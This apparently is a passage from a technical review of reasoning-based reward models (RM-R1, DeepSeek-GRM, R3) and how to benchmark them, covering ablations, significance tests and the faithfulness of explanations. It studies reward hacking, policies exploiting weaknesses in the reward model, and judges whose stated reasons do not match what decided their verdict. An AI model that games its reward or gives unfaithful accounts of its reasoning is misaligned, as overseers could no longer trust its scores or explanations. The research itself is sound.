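| Untrained | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| + rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
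| + task sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| + distillation (full RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 3.7 points of the 5.6-point total gain, and the rubric accounts for 0.6, about a ninth. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone is "insufficient" and improves hard chat and reasoning only slightly. This understates the gain on reasoning, which rose from 86.3% to 94.4%.

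The small steps are also hard to tell apart from chance. RewardBench has roughly 3,000 comparisons in four unequal categories, so each average has a sampling error of about 0.6 points. Testing every version on the same comparisons removes some of that error, but not the random variation between training runs. The changes within categories are more informative. Task sorting raised reasoning accuracy by 2.1 points, as expected if solving the problem first helps. Distillation mostly restored the accuracy on easy chat that had been lost in reinforcement learning, and it lowered reasoning accuracy by about a point, although the paper reports improvement in every area.

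Chen and colleagues also trained judges from DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had already learned long reasoning from 800,000 examples. The prompt printed for these judges is shorter and mentions neither rubrics nor task types. At 32 billion parameters, this version averaged 81.5% over three benchmarks, against 81.2% for the version with rubrics. At 7 billion, it averaged 69.2% against 73.9%, so already knowing how to reason at length does not replace the rest of the training in a small model.

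The 0.6-point difference measures the value of making the judge write down its criteria first, not the full value of using criteria, because the version without a rubric prompt could still think of them as it reasoned. The effect may also be larger on benchmarks other than RewardBench, since OpenRubrics found its biggest gain on precise instructions and a loss on plain chat.

### Reasoning, or just better training?

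To test whether the reasoning itself helps, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model to output only the correct verdict. Trained on all the data, this answer-only judge averaged 77.4% over three benchmarks, while RM-R1 averaged 81.2%. Reasoning made little difference on RewardBench (91.4% with it, 90.9% without) and more on RM-Bench (79.1% with, 75.4% without), which has more math and code. Most of the gap in the averages came from RMB, a broad collection of real-world scenarios (73.0% with, 65.9% without).

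The two judges differ in more than reasoning, however. RM-R1 was trained on reasoning from Claude and o3 and then with reinforcement learning, while the answer-only judge was trained only to imitate labels. One control put the model through the distillation stage and then trained it to answer immediately. It reached 77.8%, so exposure to the stronger models' reasoning helped little when the judge didn't write out any reasoning itself. Reinforcement learning is the difference that remains untested. A fairer comparison would use an answer-only judge trained with GRPO on the same rewards.

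A comparison on the 9,000 distillation examples alone avoids this problem, since neither judge was trained with reinforcement learning. The reasoning judge scored 79.2% and the answer-only judge 76.6%. Even the smaller dataset with reasoning gave better results than the full dataset without it. Some of that advantage must come from the stronger models that wrote the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning by training versions of a 14-billion-parameter judge with limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. They tested each version under the same limit it had in training, and average accuracy rose with the limit. This is the paper's clearest evidence that depth, measured in reasoning tokens, improves accuracy, because the model, the data and the training settings stayed the same.

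However, the starting point was a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, which already writes long chains of reasoning, so a 512-token limit changes its usual way of reasoning as well as reducing how much it reasons. A judge trained to reason briefly from the start might lose much less. The limits are also maximums, so they don't show how many tokens the judges used.

Larger models also scored higher. The version built on ordinary Qwen models averaged 73.9% at 7 billion parameters, 77.8% at 14 billion and 81.2% at 32 billion. Training also improved the larger models more, relative to their starting scores. Chen and colleagues fit a straight line to these three gains, extend it to 72 billion parameters and say the result supports a scaling law, but three points are weak evidence for one.

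### Combining several judgements

A judge can write several judgements and combine them instead of writing one long one, as DeepSeek-GRM does. For each judgement, it reads a prompt with any number of responses, writes principles for judging them, critiques each response against the principles and scores it from 1 to 10. The principles are in effect a rubric, and the judge writes a new one every time.

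Liu and colleagues call their training method self-principled critique tuning. They first have the model judge labeled examples. They discard judgements that disagree with the label, along with examples the model always gets right, and fine-tune on the rest. For examples the model struggles with, they add judgements written with the answer in the prompt as a hint, though these hints led to shortened critiques. Leaving out the hinted judgements lowered the score by 0.8 points, and leaving out the unhinted ones lowered it by 1.4.

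Then comes reinforcement learning with GRPO. For two or more responses the judge earns

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the best response gets a higher score than every other,}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The judge's reward depends only on which response it scores highest. Scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6 earn the same reward as 9, 3, 3 and 3, so training doesn't teach the judge to get the distances between scores right, but GRPO relies on those distances when it uses the scores to train a policy.

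To combine $k$ judgements, the system adds up the scores each response received:

$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}.$$

For example, three runs might score response A at 7, 6 and 8, and response B at 7, 7 and 6. The first run is a tie and the second favors B, but A wins 21 to 20 overall. Each run uses new principles and a new order of responses, which partly evens out position bias. Summing also allows finer distinctions than a single score, since 32 runs can produce totals from 32 to 320.

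Adding up scores from several runs helps only if the scores differ. Liu and colleagues tried it with a different type of judge, which writes a critique and then produces its score from a scalar output. The critiques varied a lot but the scores hardly did, and eight samples raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Adding scores also can't remove an error that every run shares, such as a general preference for long responses.

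A further refinement is a meta reward model, a scalar model trained to predict whether a judgement is correct. The system keeps the half of the judgements with the best predictions and adds up only those. The 27-billion-parameter judge had these average accuracies over several benchmarks:

| Judgements | Simple sum | Sum of the better half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

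Summing 32 judgements gains 1.1 points over the 69.9% reached by a single judgement in which the judge always wrote its most probable token, for about 32 times the computation. The paper reports a larger gain of 3.1 points because its baseline, 67.9%, is for a judgement sampled with some randomness. Filtering the judgements with the meta reward model adds another 1.8 points, so it accounts for most of the improvement over 69.9%. Keeping only the judgement that the meta reward model rated highest gave 71.5%, better than the simple sum of all 32.

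On RewardBench, summing 32 judgements from the 27-billion-parameter judge worked about as well as using one judgement from a 671-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way. Extra computation at judging time can make up for some lack of capability, at least on a fixed test.

Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a large model known for long chains of reasoning, and found that it judged worse than a fine-tuned 236-billion-parameter model. They conclude that long reasoning doesn't significantly improve general judging, which seems to contradict RM-R1's token sweep. But the test used only 300 examples, and nobody had trained DeepSeek-R1 as a judge. In *R3*, by Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.3% on RewardBench when it compared pairs of responses, above the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM's single-judgement score of 86.0%. RM-R1's sweep is the better evidence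 because it changed only the token budget.

The principles seem to contribute more here than the rubrics did in RM-R1. Without them, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5%, and summing eight judgements did not close the gap. Principles were less reliable before any training. GPT-4o scored 75.9% on hard chat with its own principles and 76.1% without them. Keeping only the principles that had led to the right answer raised its accuracy to 77.8%, but that filter uses the test examples' labels, which a judge in actual use wouldn't have.

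Judging by principles also works less well on problems with a definite solution. At picking out correct answers to such problems, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8%, while a scalar model trained on compatible data scored 66.7%. RM-R1 addresses this weakness by solving the problem first. On RewardBench's reasoning category, the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 built on ordinary Qwen scored 92.0%, while DeepSeek-GRM, at nearly twice the size, scored 83.8%. The two started from different models, so not all of that difference is due to the method.

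### Accepting any rubric

RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM generate their own criteria, but a hospital or bank that has paid experts for a rubric would want the judge to use it. R3, by Anugraha and colleagues, takes a rubric as input, along with the task and one or two responses, and returns its reasoning and a verdict. The verdict can be a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two responses, or true or false. The paper calls R3 "rubric-agnostic", meaning that the criteria can change without retraining, though R3 still needs a rubric.

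R3's training data was drawn from more than 4 million examples from 45 public sources. The team grouped them by meaning and picked a varied set of 20,000. Where an example had no rubric, they used a template or had GPT-4.1 mini write one. DeepSeek-R1 then judged every example, and GPT-4.1 mini shortened judgements of more than 4,096 tokens. Dropping the examples with wrong verdicts left about 14,000. A stricter version also dropped every example that a 4-billion-parameter model got right five times out of five without reasoning, which left 4,000. R3 learns by imitation alone, with the same kind of loss as RM-R1's first stage.

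Anugraha and colleagues then removed parts of the training data for the 14-billion-parameter version. Removing reasoning lowered scores more than removing rubrics on both RM-Bench and RewardBench. On RM-Bench, the model scored 83.5% when trained on the full data, 76.3% without rubrics and 71.2% without reasoning. The losses were smaller on RewardBench, where the score fell from 90.2% to 87.9% without rubrics and 82.6% without reasoning. Rubrics clearly contribute more here than in RM-R1's ablation, perhaps because R3 has to handle tasks where only the rubric defines what a score of 3 means.

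Removing the short explanations that accompany R3's scores barely changed its performance (83.1% on RM-Bench). R3 writes each explanation after the score, so only the reasoning before the score can affect it.

It is less certain how faithfully R3 follows an unfamiliar rubric. Every test example came with a new rubric, and the researchers count this as generalization, but they had no familiar rubrics for comparison. A more direct test would keep the same two responses and change the rubric so that the other response should win.

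### Imitation or reinforcement

R3 skips reinforcement learning because of the compute it requires. In a side experiment on the 14,000 examples, imitation took about 8 GPU hours and reinforcement learning about 112. Reinforcement learning scored 83.8% on RM-Bench, against 83.5% for imitation, and 89.7% on RewardBench, against 90.2%. Imitating half the examples and using reinforcement learning on the other half scored 75.7% on RM-Bench, nearly 8 points below imitating all of them, although R3 claims the two approaches work about equally well. The split version also scored below the untrained model, which reached 81.5%, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

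*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found nearly the opposite. A 4-billion-parameter judge had to predict preferences between stories, using labels from a stronger "gold judge" that were treated as correct. Its accuracy started at 60.0%. Training it on its own successful reasoning (STaR) brought accuracy to 60.7%, distillation from a 32-billion-parameter model brought it to 64.7%, and GRPO brought it to 83.2%.

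The results probably disagree because the judges had different things left to learn. R3's base model could already reason well, and many of its tasks have answers that a capable model can work out, so practice could add little. In the story experiment, the model had to learn one particular judge's taste, and thousands of rewards for matching that judge's verdicts contain far more information about it than another model's reasoning does. RM-R1 falls in between. On RewardBench, distillation alone raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 85.8% to 89.0%, reinforcement learning with rubrics and task sorting raised it to 90.8%, and the combination raised it to 91.4%.

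A judge may be highly accurate after GRPO because it has learned the preferences in its training labels, including the arbitrary ones, rather than because it has become better at reasoning about quality in general.

### Spending the reasoning where it helps

Later judges mostly change how the reasoning is organized, or when the judge reasons at all. BR-RM, the judge in *Think Twice* (2025), works in two turns. In the first, it picks one to three important dimensions from a fixed list and looks for problems in each response along those dimensions only. In the second, it reviews those problems in a set order of importance, for example correctness, then process, then presentation, and gives its verdict. BR-RM gives up some of the flexibility of RM-R1, which creates its own criteria and weights for each chat prompt, in exchange for a narrower focus and a second look. Rubric-ARM, described earlier,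 instead gets its rubric from a separate model.

Comparing these judges is difficult because even the same judge gets different scores in different papers. When *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) retested the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, the version built on ordinary Qwen scored 82.3% on RewardBench and 75.1% on RM-Bench. Chen and colleagues had reported 85.2% and 70.2%. Since these two evaluations of one model differ by 3 to 5 points, a lead of one or two points is hard to take seriously when the scores come from separate papers.

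Two designs from 2026 reduce how much the judge reasons. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines a scalar reward model and a reasoning judge in one network. The fast mode outputs a score directly, and the slow mode, if needed, can reuse the computation already done on the prompt and response. Other systems send only uncertain cases to a separate, stronger judge. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues also suggest lightweight or staged checking when a system must score many responses.

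*Reason Only When Needed* (2026) uses the model's own uncertainty to decide whether to reason. Its 32-billion-parameter judge scored 91.5% on RewardBench, and 95.4% in the reasoning category. RM-R1, which reasons about every comparison, scored 91.4% and 95.2% with a Qwen model of the same size. On that benchmark, at least, many comparisons seem easy enough to judge without a long chain of reasoning. The approach depends on the judge's uncertainty being a reliable sign of error, because a confident mistake, like the scalar model's 0.999 for the wrong cable bill, would never trigger the reasoning.

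## Measuring how often the judge is right

The percentages reported for RM-R1 and its rivals are static accuracies, meaning the share of a fixed set of comparisons in which the judge prefers the response that the test's makers consider better. Developers ultimately want to know whether a policy improves when it trains on the judge's scores. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, point out that testing this directly requires training a new policy for every candidate judge. That is too expensive to do routinely, so developers have to use static accuracy as a proxy.

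### What the test sets contain

*RewardBench* (2024) established the basic format of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. *RM-Bench* (2024) added deliberate variations in style. RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), and JudgeBench concentrates on hard questions with a right answer. Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part for human preferences and one for correctness. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the pairs of responses with groups of four.

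| Test | What the judge compares | Where the labels come from | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning | Earlier evaluations with hand-checked labels; working code against buggy code | 50% |
| RM-Bench | Right and wrong responses, each in three styles | Correctness | 50% |
| RMB | Pairs and longer lists | Agreement with people or a language model | 50% on pairs |
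| JudgeBench | Pairs of answers to hard questions | Correctness | 50% |
| PPE, preference | 16,038 pairs from the website Chatbot Arena | Users' votes | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts | Automatic checks, such as unit tests | 50% on pairs |
| RewardBench 2 | One good response and three bad ones, for most of 1,865 prompts | Different for each of six domains | 25% |

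The labels in RewardBench 2 vary in quality. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checked each response. For math, the team took a majority vote among the models' answers and then verified every example by hand. For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree on the label, and people only spot-checked the results, so a judge that makes the same factual errors as those models will score higher than it should.

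One domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Otherwise GRPO could train the policy to prefer "red" to "green". *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that grouping similar scores widened the gap for three of four reward models.

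RewardBench no longer separates good reward models very well. In the comparisons reported in *Think Twice*, a 27-billion-parameter scalar model scored 93.8% on RewardBench but only 67.3% on RM-Bench and 60.2% on RMB. Some of this gap may come from tuning models to RewardBench. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) warned that optimizing too hard for one reward benchmark can lower results on the others.

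Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on their new benchmark than on the old one. Much of that drop could come from the format, which requires the judge to rank one good response above three bad ones. If a judge has a 90% chance of ranking the good response above each bad one, and its errors are independent, it will rank the good response above all three only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time.

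Early in 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues claimed the best results to date on RM-Bench (87.1%) and JudgeBench (82.0%) in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They also tested 19 recent language models as judges and found that accuracy hardly distinguished the strongest from the rest. On PPE's human preferences, the best entry in 2024 combined several judges and agreed with users only 68.6% of the time. People disagree about which chat response is better, so a perfect score there is probably out of reach.

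The top score that Malik and colleagues list for RewardBench 2 is 84.1%, from a scalar reward model with just 8 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5%. This suggests that good judging doesn't always require written reasoning. But Gemini did better on the math questions, scoring 89.8% to the reward model's 77.6%. The list dates from 2025 and leaves out newer judges.

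### Testing the rubric and its criteria

A judge can misjudge several criteria and still pick the better response. Some recent tests therefore examine the rubric separately from the verdict. *RubricBench* tests the judge with no rubric, with its own rubric, and with a human one. Accuracy with the human rubric shows how well the judge can apply good criteria, and the drop in accuracy when it uses its own rubric shows the effect of writing bad ones.

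*PReMISE* (2026) has three judges vote on five properties of every criterion: whether it measures a single behavior, avoids contradicting itself, depends only on information the judge has, describes high and low scores concretely, and makes clear when it applies. It then compares a judge's accuracy with and without the rubric. A rubric can pass all five checks without making the judge more accurate.

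*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* takes another approach, mixing a rubric's own criteria with generic statements about quality and criteria from related subjects. If the rubric is good, raters should rate its own criteria as clearly more relevant than the added ones. However, the raters are language models playing experts, so they may agree on something that a real expert would reject.

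*RubricCraft* (2026) tests rubrics for spreadsheet tasks. It grades the same output again to see whether the verdict changes, and it compares each rubric with a simpler one that the same model wrote from the prompt alone. It also uses an outside standard, a program that compares the finished spreadsheet with a reference cell by cell.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes the halo effect, a known weakness in human grading where a rater's overall impression of a response influences the score on each criterion. A test set for judges should therefore include responses that are excellent except for one failed criterion. Otherwise a judge could score every criterion by its overall impression and still look accurate.

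### Running the test properly

A judge that always picks the first of two responses scores 50% if the better response comes first in half the pairs, the same as guessing. If we present every pair in both orders and give credit only when both verdicts are right, its score falls to 0%, while a judge that tosses a coin each time scores about 25%.

Real judges fall in between. If a judge is right 80% of the time in each order, it can score from 60% to 80% on the stricter count. If it scores 70%, the order must have changed the verdict on 20% of the pairs. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares responses in both orders. Four responses have 24 possible orders, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shuffles the responses and averages three runs instead of trying every order. Pointwise judges avoid the problem, but they often produce ties, so the tester needs a rule for scoring them, such as half credit.

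Generated verdicts can also be missing or unreadable. A reasoning judge may run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict, or word its choice in a way that the scoring program can't interpret. If 900 of 1,000 verdicts are readable and 765 of those are right, the judge's accuracy is 85% when the tester excludes the 100 failures and 76.5% when the tester counts them as errors. The second figure is closer to how often a policy would receive a correct reward, because a missing verdict provides no useful reward. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) usefully reports that its four rubric judges returned 3,145 valid scores out of an expected 3,168.

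Length is a subtler problem. In the math part of RewardBench, people wrote the correct solutions and an early version of GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens because people skip steps, while machine-written solutions to such problems averaged 407 (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*). A judge could do well on these pairs just by preferring the shorter solution.

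Frick and colleagues included a baseline that always picks the longer response. It scored 46% on their correctness tests overall and 31% on code, so the longer program was usually the wrong one. Anyone assembling a new test set can run the same baseline and report accuracy separately for pairs where the better response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. RM-Bench tests for the effect of style in a similar way. It writes each correct response in a concise, a detailed and a heavily formatted version, and compares each version with all three versions of the wrong response. The most revealing comparison is between a plain correct response and a heavily formatted wrong one.

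A test also needs an estimate of chance variation. For an accuracy $A$ measured on $N$ independent comparisons, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}.$$

If two judges score 80% and 82% on 1,000 pairs each, their standard errors are about 1.3 and 1.2 points. If they judged different pairs, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it could easily be noise.

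If both judged the same pairs, a paired test is more sensitive. It uses only the pairs on which exactly one judge was right. Let $b$ be the number that only the better judge got right and $c$ the number that only the other got right. Then

$$z \approx \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}, \qquad b - c = 20.$$

With $b = 40$ and $c = 20$, $z$ is about 2.6, and chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time. With $b = 110$ and $c = 90$, $z$ is 1.4, and the lead may well be luck. Both cases can have the same two accuracies, so readers can't tell them apart if a paper reports only the accuracies.

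Both calculations treat the comparisons as independent. PPE takes five pairs from each set of responses to a prompt, so a judge that misunderstands the prompt may get all five wrong. The tester should then estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. This resampling method is called the bootstrap, and *RubricCraft* uses a paired version of it.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

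To test this with real users, Frick and colleagues had nine scalar reward models rank 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's preferences. They put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous responses, and collected 12,190 votes. Across the nine reward models, accuracy on PPE's human preferences had a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' final ratings, while RewardBench scores had a negative correlation.

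With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around the 0.77 correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also examined many combinations of metrics and subjects, and the highest of many correlations tends to overstate the true relationship. But the voters didn't know which policy was which, and no other study here measures success as directly. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated of the nine policies, and a 7-billion-parameter model did better than a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family.

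A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the outcome slightly better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) uses such results to argue for leaderboards designed to find failures instead of averaging scores.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a more controlled setup without human judgement. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model on data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each took a turn as the gold judge while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes. The measure of success was how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it trained on a substitute:

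$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J^{*}(\pi_{\text{substitute}}) - J^{*}(\pi_0)}{J^{*}(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J^{*}(\pi_0)}.$$

$J^{*}$ is the average score from the gold judge, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The measure is 1 if the substitute worked as well as the gold judge, and negative if training made the policy worse. Accuracy correlated with this measure at 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several responses (best-of-$n$ sampling), and at 0.64 when it was used to train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO.

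Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if a judge's errors were pure noise. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the share $d$ of any gain in the judge's score that is a real gain depends only on accuracy:

$$d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the number, not the policy. About 35% of a gain is real at 70% accuracy, 65% at 80%, and 90% at 90%. But their reward models didn't all follow the expected curve, and pairs with similar accuracy differed a lot in how far the true score eventually fell. Accuracy doesn't distinguish random errors from consistent ones, but a policy can learn to exploit only the consistent ones.

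Malik and colleagues also found that benchmark scores were more closely linked to results in selection than in training. They had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses, and RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but compatible ones with scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies that were about equally good. Some incompatible reward models barely helped despite high scores, because they came from a different line of models than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts.

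Kim and colleagues asked which test design works best, using 14 reward models and only math problems, where correctness is clear. For each reward model they measured overoptimization, the growing distance between its score and true quality as selection gets stronger:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

The curve $f$ is true quality and $g$ is the reward model's score. Both depend on $x$, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the responses from the policy's usual ones. Then they checked how much of the variation in $\gamma$ each design could explain ($r^2$, the square of the correlation):

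| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early GPT-4 (as in RewardBench) | 0.03 |
| One from GPT-4o in three styles | One from GPT-4o in three styles (as in RM-Bench) | 0.41 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

These figures are for one of the two policies. With only 14 reward models, the difference between 0.82 and 0.94 may not mean much, but the one between 0.03 and 0.94 does. Varied responses from many models make a far better test than one response in several styles. But Kim and colleagues warn against trying to match $\gamma$ perfectly, because some of the designs that matched it most closely were worse at predicting PPO results.

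The evidence is mixed on whether a developer should test the judge on responses from the policy it will train. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's responses with the policy's own, the rank correlation with the PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and for best-of-$n$ sampling it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. But their reward models all came from the same Llama model as the policy, so the experiment could hardly detect a judge that misjudges one particular policy's responses. The mismatches that Malik and colleagues found are a good reason to include the policy's responses alongside those of other models. For PPO, the most informative pairs in Wen and colleagues' experiment matched a very good response with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy toward the top of the quality range.

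These studies mostly used scalar reward models. *R-Align* (2026) studied judges that write out their reasons and found a correlation of only 0.37 between the judges' accuracy on one preference dataset and the quality of the policies trained with them. However, the judges' accuracies all fell between about 73% and 76%, and even a useful measure can show a weak correlation over such a narrow range.

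Accuracy counts every error equally, which may partly explain why it can be a poor predictor of the trained policy's quality. Misranking two responses that the policy would almost never write should do little damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) therefore weights wrong rankings by the harm they would do in training. This weighted accuracy usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

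## Testing whether the explanation accounts for the score

Neither an accuracy test nor the policy's training uses a judge's reasons. But developers read those reasons to find out what the judge rewards, and if the reasons are misleading, developers will look for problems in the wrong place.

An explanation can be good in three ways. It is plausible if it would convince a reader. It has high rationale consistency if it gives the reasons that people gave for the same preference. It is faithful if it reports what determined the score. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) warns that more capable models may write more plausible reasoning that is no more faithful.

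*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, has an example that helps separate the three. The task is to write ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. A human expert preferred response B because response A left out the product's name, went over the limit and used hashtags, although B failed to mention playing "in advance". OpenAI's o3 also preferred B, and its reasons covered three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini preferred B too, but its reasons matched none of the expert's points: B labeled its ads "Under 100 Characters", used emojis and separated the options clearly.

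o3 does much better than o3-mini on rationale consistency, but o3-mini's explanation may be more faithful. If the emojis and labels did decide its verdict, o3-mini accurately described a bad judgement. o3 could have chosen B first and found good reasons afterwards, and comparing a judge's reasons with a person's can't rule this out. Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their comparison doesn't show that any model was deceiving anyone.

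### Lucky verdicts

Bad reasoning rarely reaches the right answer to a math problem, because there are so many wrong ones, but a judge choosing between two responses can guess correctly half the time. Suppose a judge reasons correctly about 60% of the comparisons and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 80%, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach the right answer with flawed reasoning. It tested them on MATH-500, a set of math problems, and HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the math solutions with reference solutions and the judges' critiques with the human ones. On MATH-500, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model. On HelpSteer3, the critique was flawed for 26.10%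 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.24% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. When a verdict was wrong, the critique was almost always flawed too.

In one case, two responses explained the causes of the French Revolution. The judge wrote that both were factually correct and chose the first for its better structure. The human critic also chose the first, but because the second was inaccurate. For example, it blamed the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness.

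Some of the gap between the two test sets probably comes from the measurement. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, but people can have several good reasons to prefer a response, and a critique that gives a different reason from the annotator's may count as flawed. Gemini's similarity scores are also imperfect, agreeing with the researchers' hand labels on 49 critiques between 80% and 94% of the time, depending on the formula. Errors of that size could account for a fair part of a 26% rate, though not for the near absence of such cases in math.

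The remedy is to reward the judge for its critique as well as its verdict. Simply asking another model whether a critique is correct worked badly: GPT-5 mini agreed with the hand labels only 49% of the time. It agreed 86% of the time when it extracted the main points of the judge's critique and of the human one and measured their overlap with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q},$$

where $P$ is the share of the judge's points that match a human point, and $Q$ is the share of human points that the judge found. Using $Q$ alone led to reward hacking in training, presumably because a judge can raise it by listing every criticism it can think of.

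The judge's reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has an invalid format,}\\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,}\\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5,\\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 \le 0.5, \end{cases}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. This matters most when the verdict is easy. If all eight judgements in a GRPO group pick the right response, a reward for the verdict alone gives no training signal, but with the bonus the judge learns to prefer the judgements with better critiques. For two judges of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this reward gave higher accuracy on HelpSteer3 than a verdict-only reward after about 70 training steps, and the lead lasted for the rest of the run.

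Most preference datasets have no human critiques, so Wang, Wang and colleagues train a scalar model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two responses and the judge's critique. MetaRM learns from the examples that have human critiques and scores the judge's critiques on the rest. The researchers keep updating it during training because the judge's critiques change, and they report results comparable to those from using human critiques throughout. DeepSeek-GRM's similarly named meta reward model instead selects among finished judgements.

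### Matching reasons one by one

Wang, Liu and colleagues measure rationale consistency in more detail. They sampled 250 examples from each of HelpSteer3's four domains and used GPT-5 to split each human explanation into a list of separate reasons. GPT-5 kept concrete points, such as a missing product name, and dropped general praise and repetition. They checked 93 of the lists by hand and kept examples with three to seven reasons. For creative writing, they also had three annotators list reasons for each example, and kept the 207 examples on which the annotators agreed.

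Each judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives a verdict. Another language model scores every pairing of a human reason $i$ with a judge's reason $j$ from 0 to 1. A reason that makes the same point with the same evidence scores 1, and one that is missing, contradictory or generic scores 0. Each reason can belong to only one pair, so a vague complaint that A "ignores the instructions" can't get credit for both the missing name and the broken limit. Of all the allowed ways to pair the reasons, the method takes the one with the highest total:

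$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|H_n|}\,\max_{m}\sum_{(i,j)\in m} s_{ij}.$$

Here $H_n$ is the list of human reasons for example $n$, $m$ is a one-to-one matching, and $s_{ij}$ is the score of a pair.

Among 19 recent models, more accurate judges generally had higher rationale consistency, but there were large exceptions. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash differed in the same way. Even the best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4.

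It's hard to know how bad a score of 0.4 is without knowing how well a second person's reasons would match the first person's. The limit of five reasons also caps the score at 5/7, or about 0.71, when the human list has seven. Still, the measure seems fairly stable for ranking judges. Scores from two matching models agreed almost perfectly ($r^2 = 0.983$), and the rankings on general tasks and creative writing had a correlation of 0.85.

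### Rewarding reasons and verdicts together

For training, Wang, Liu and colleagues use average precision, a measure from information retrieval that also depends on the order of the reasons. They multiply it by the correctness of the verdict:

$$R = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k}_{\text{average precision}} \times\; \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict correct}],$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match.

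Suppose the human list has four reasons, and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons match. At those positions, the shares are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so

$$R = \frac{1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{3}{4}}{4} \approx 0.60.$$

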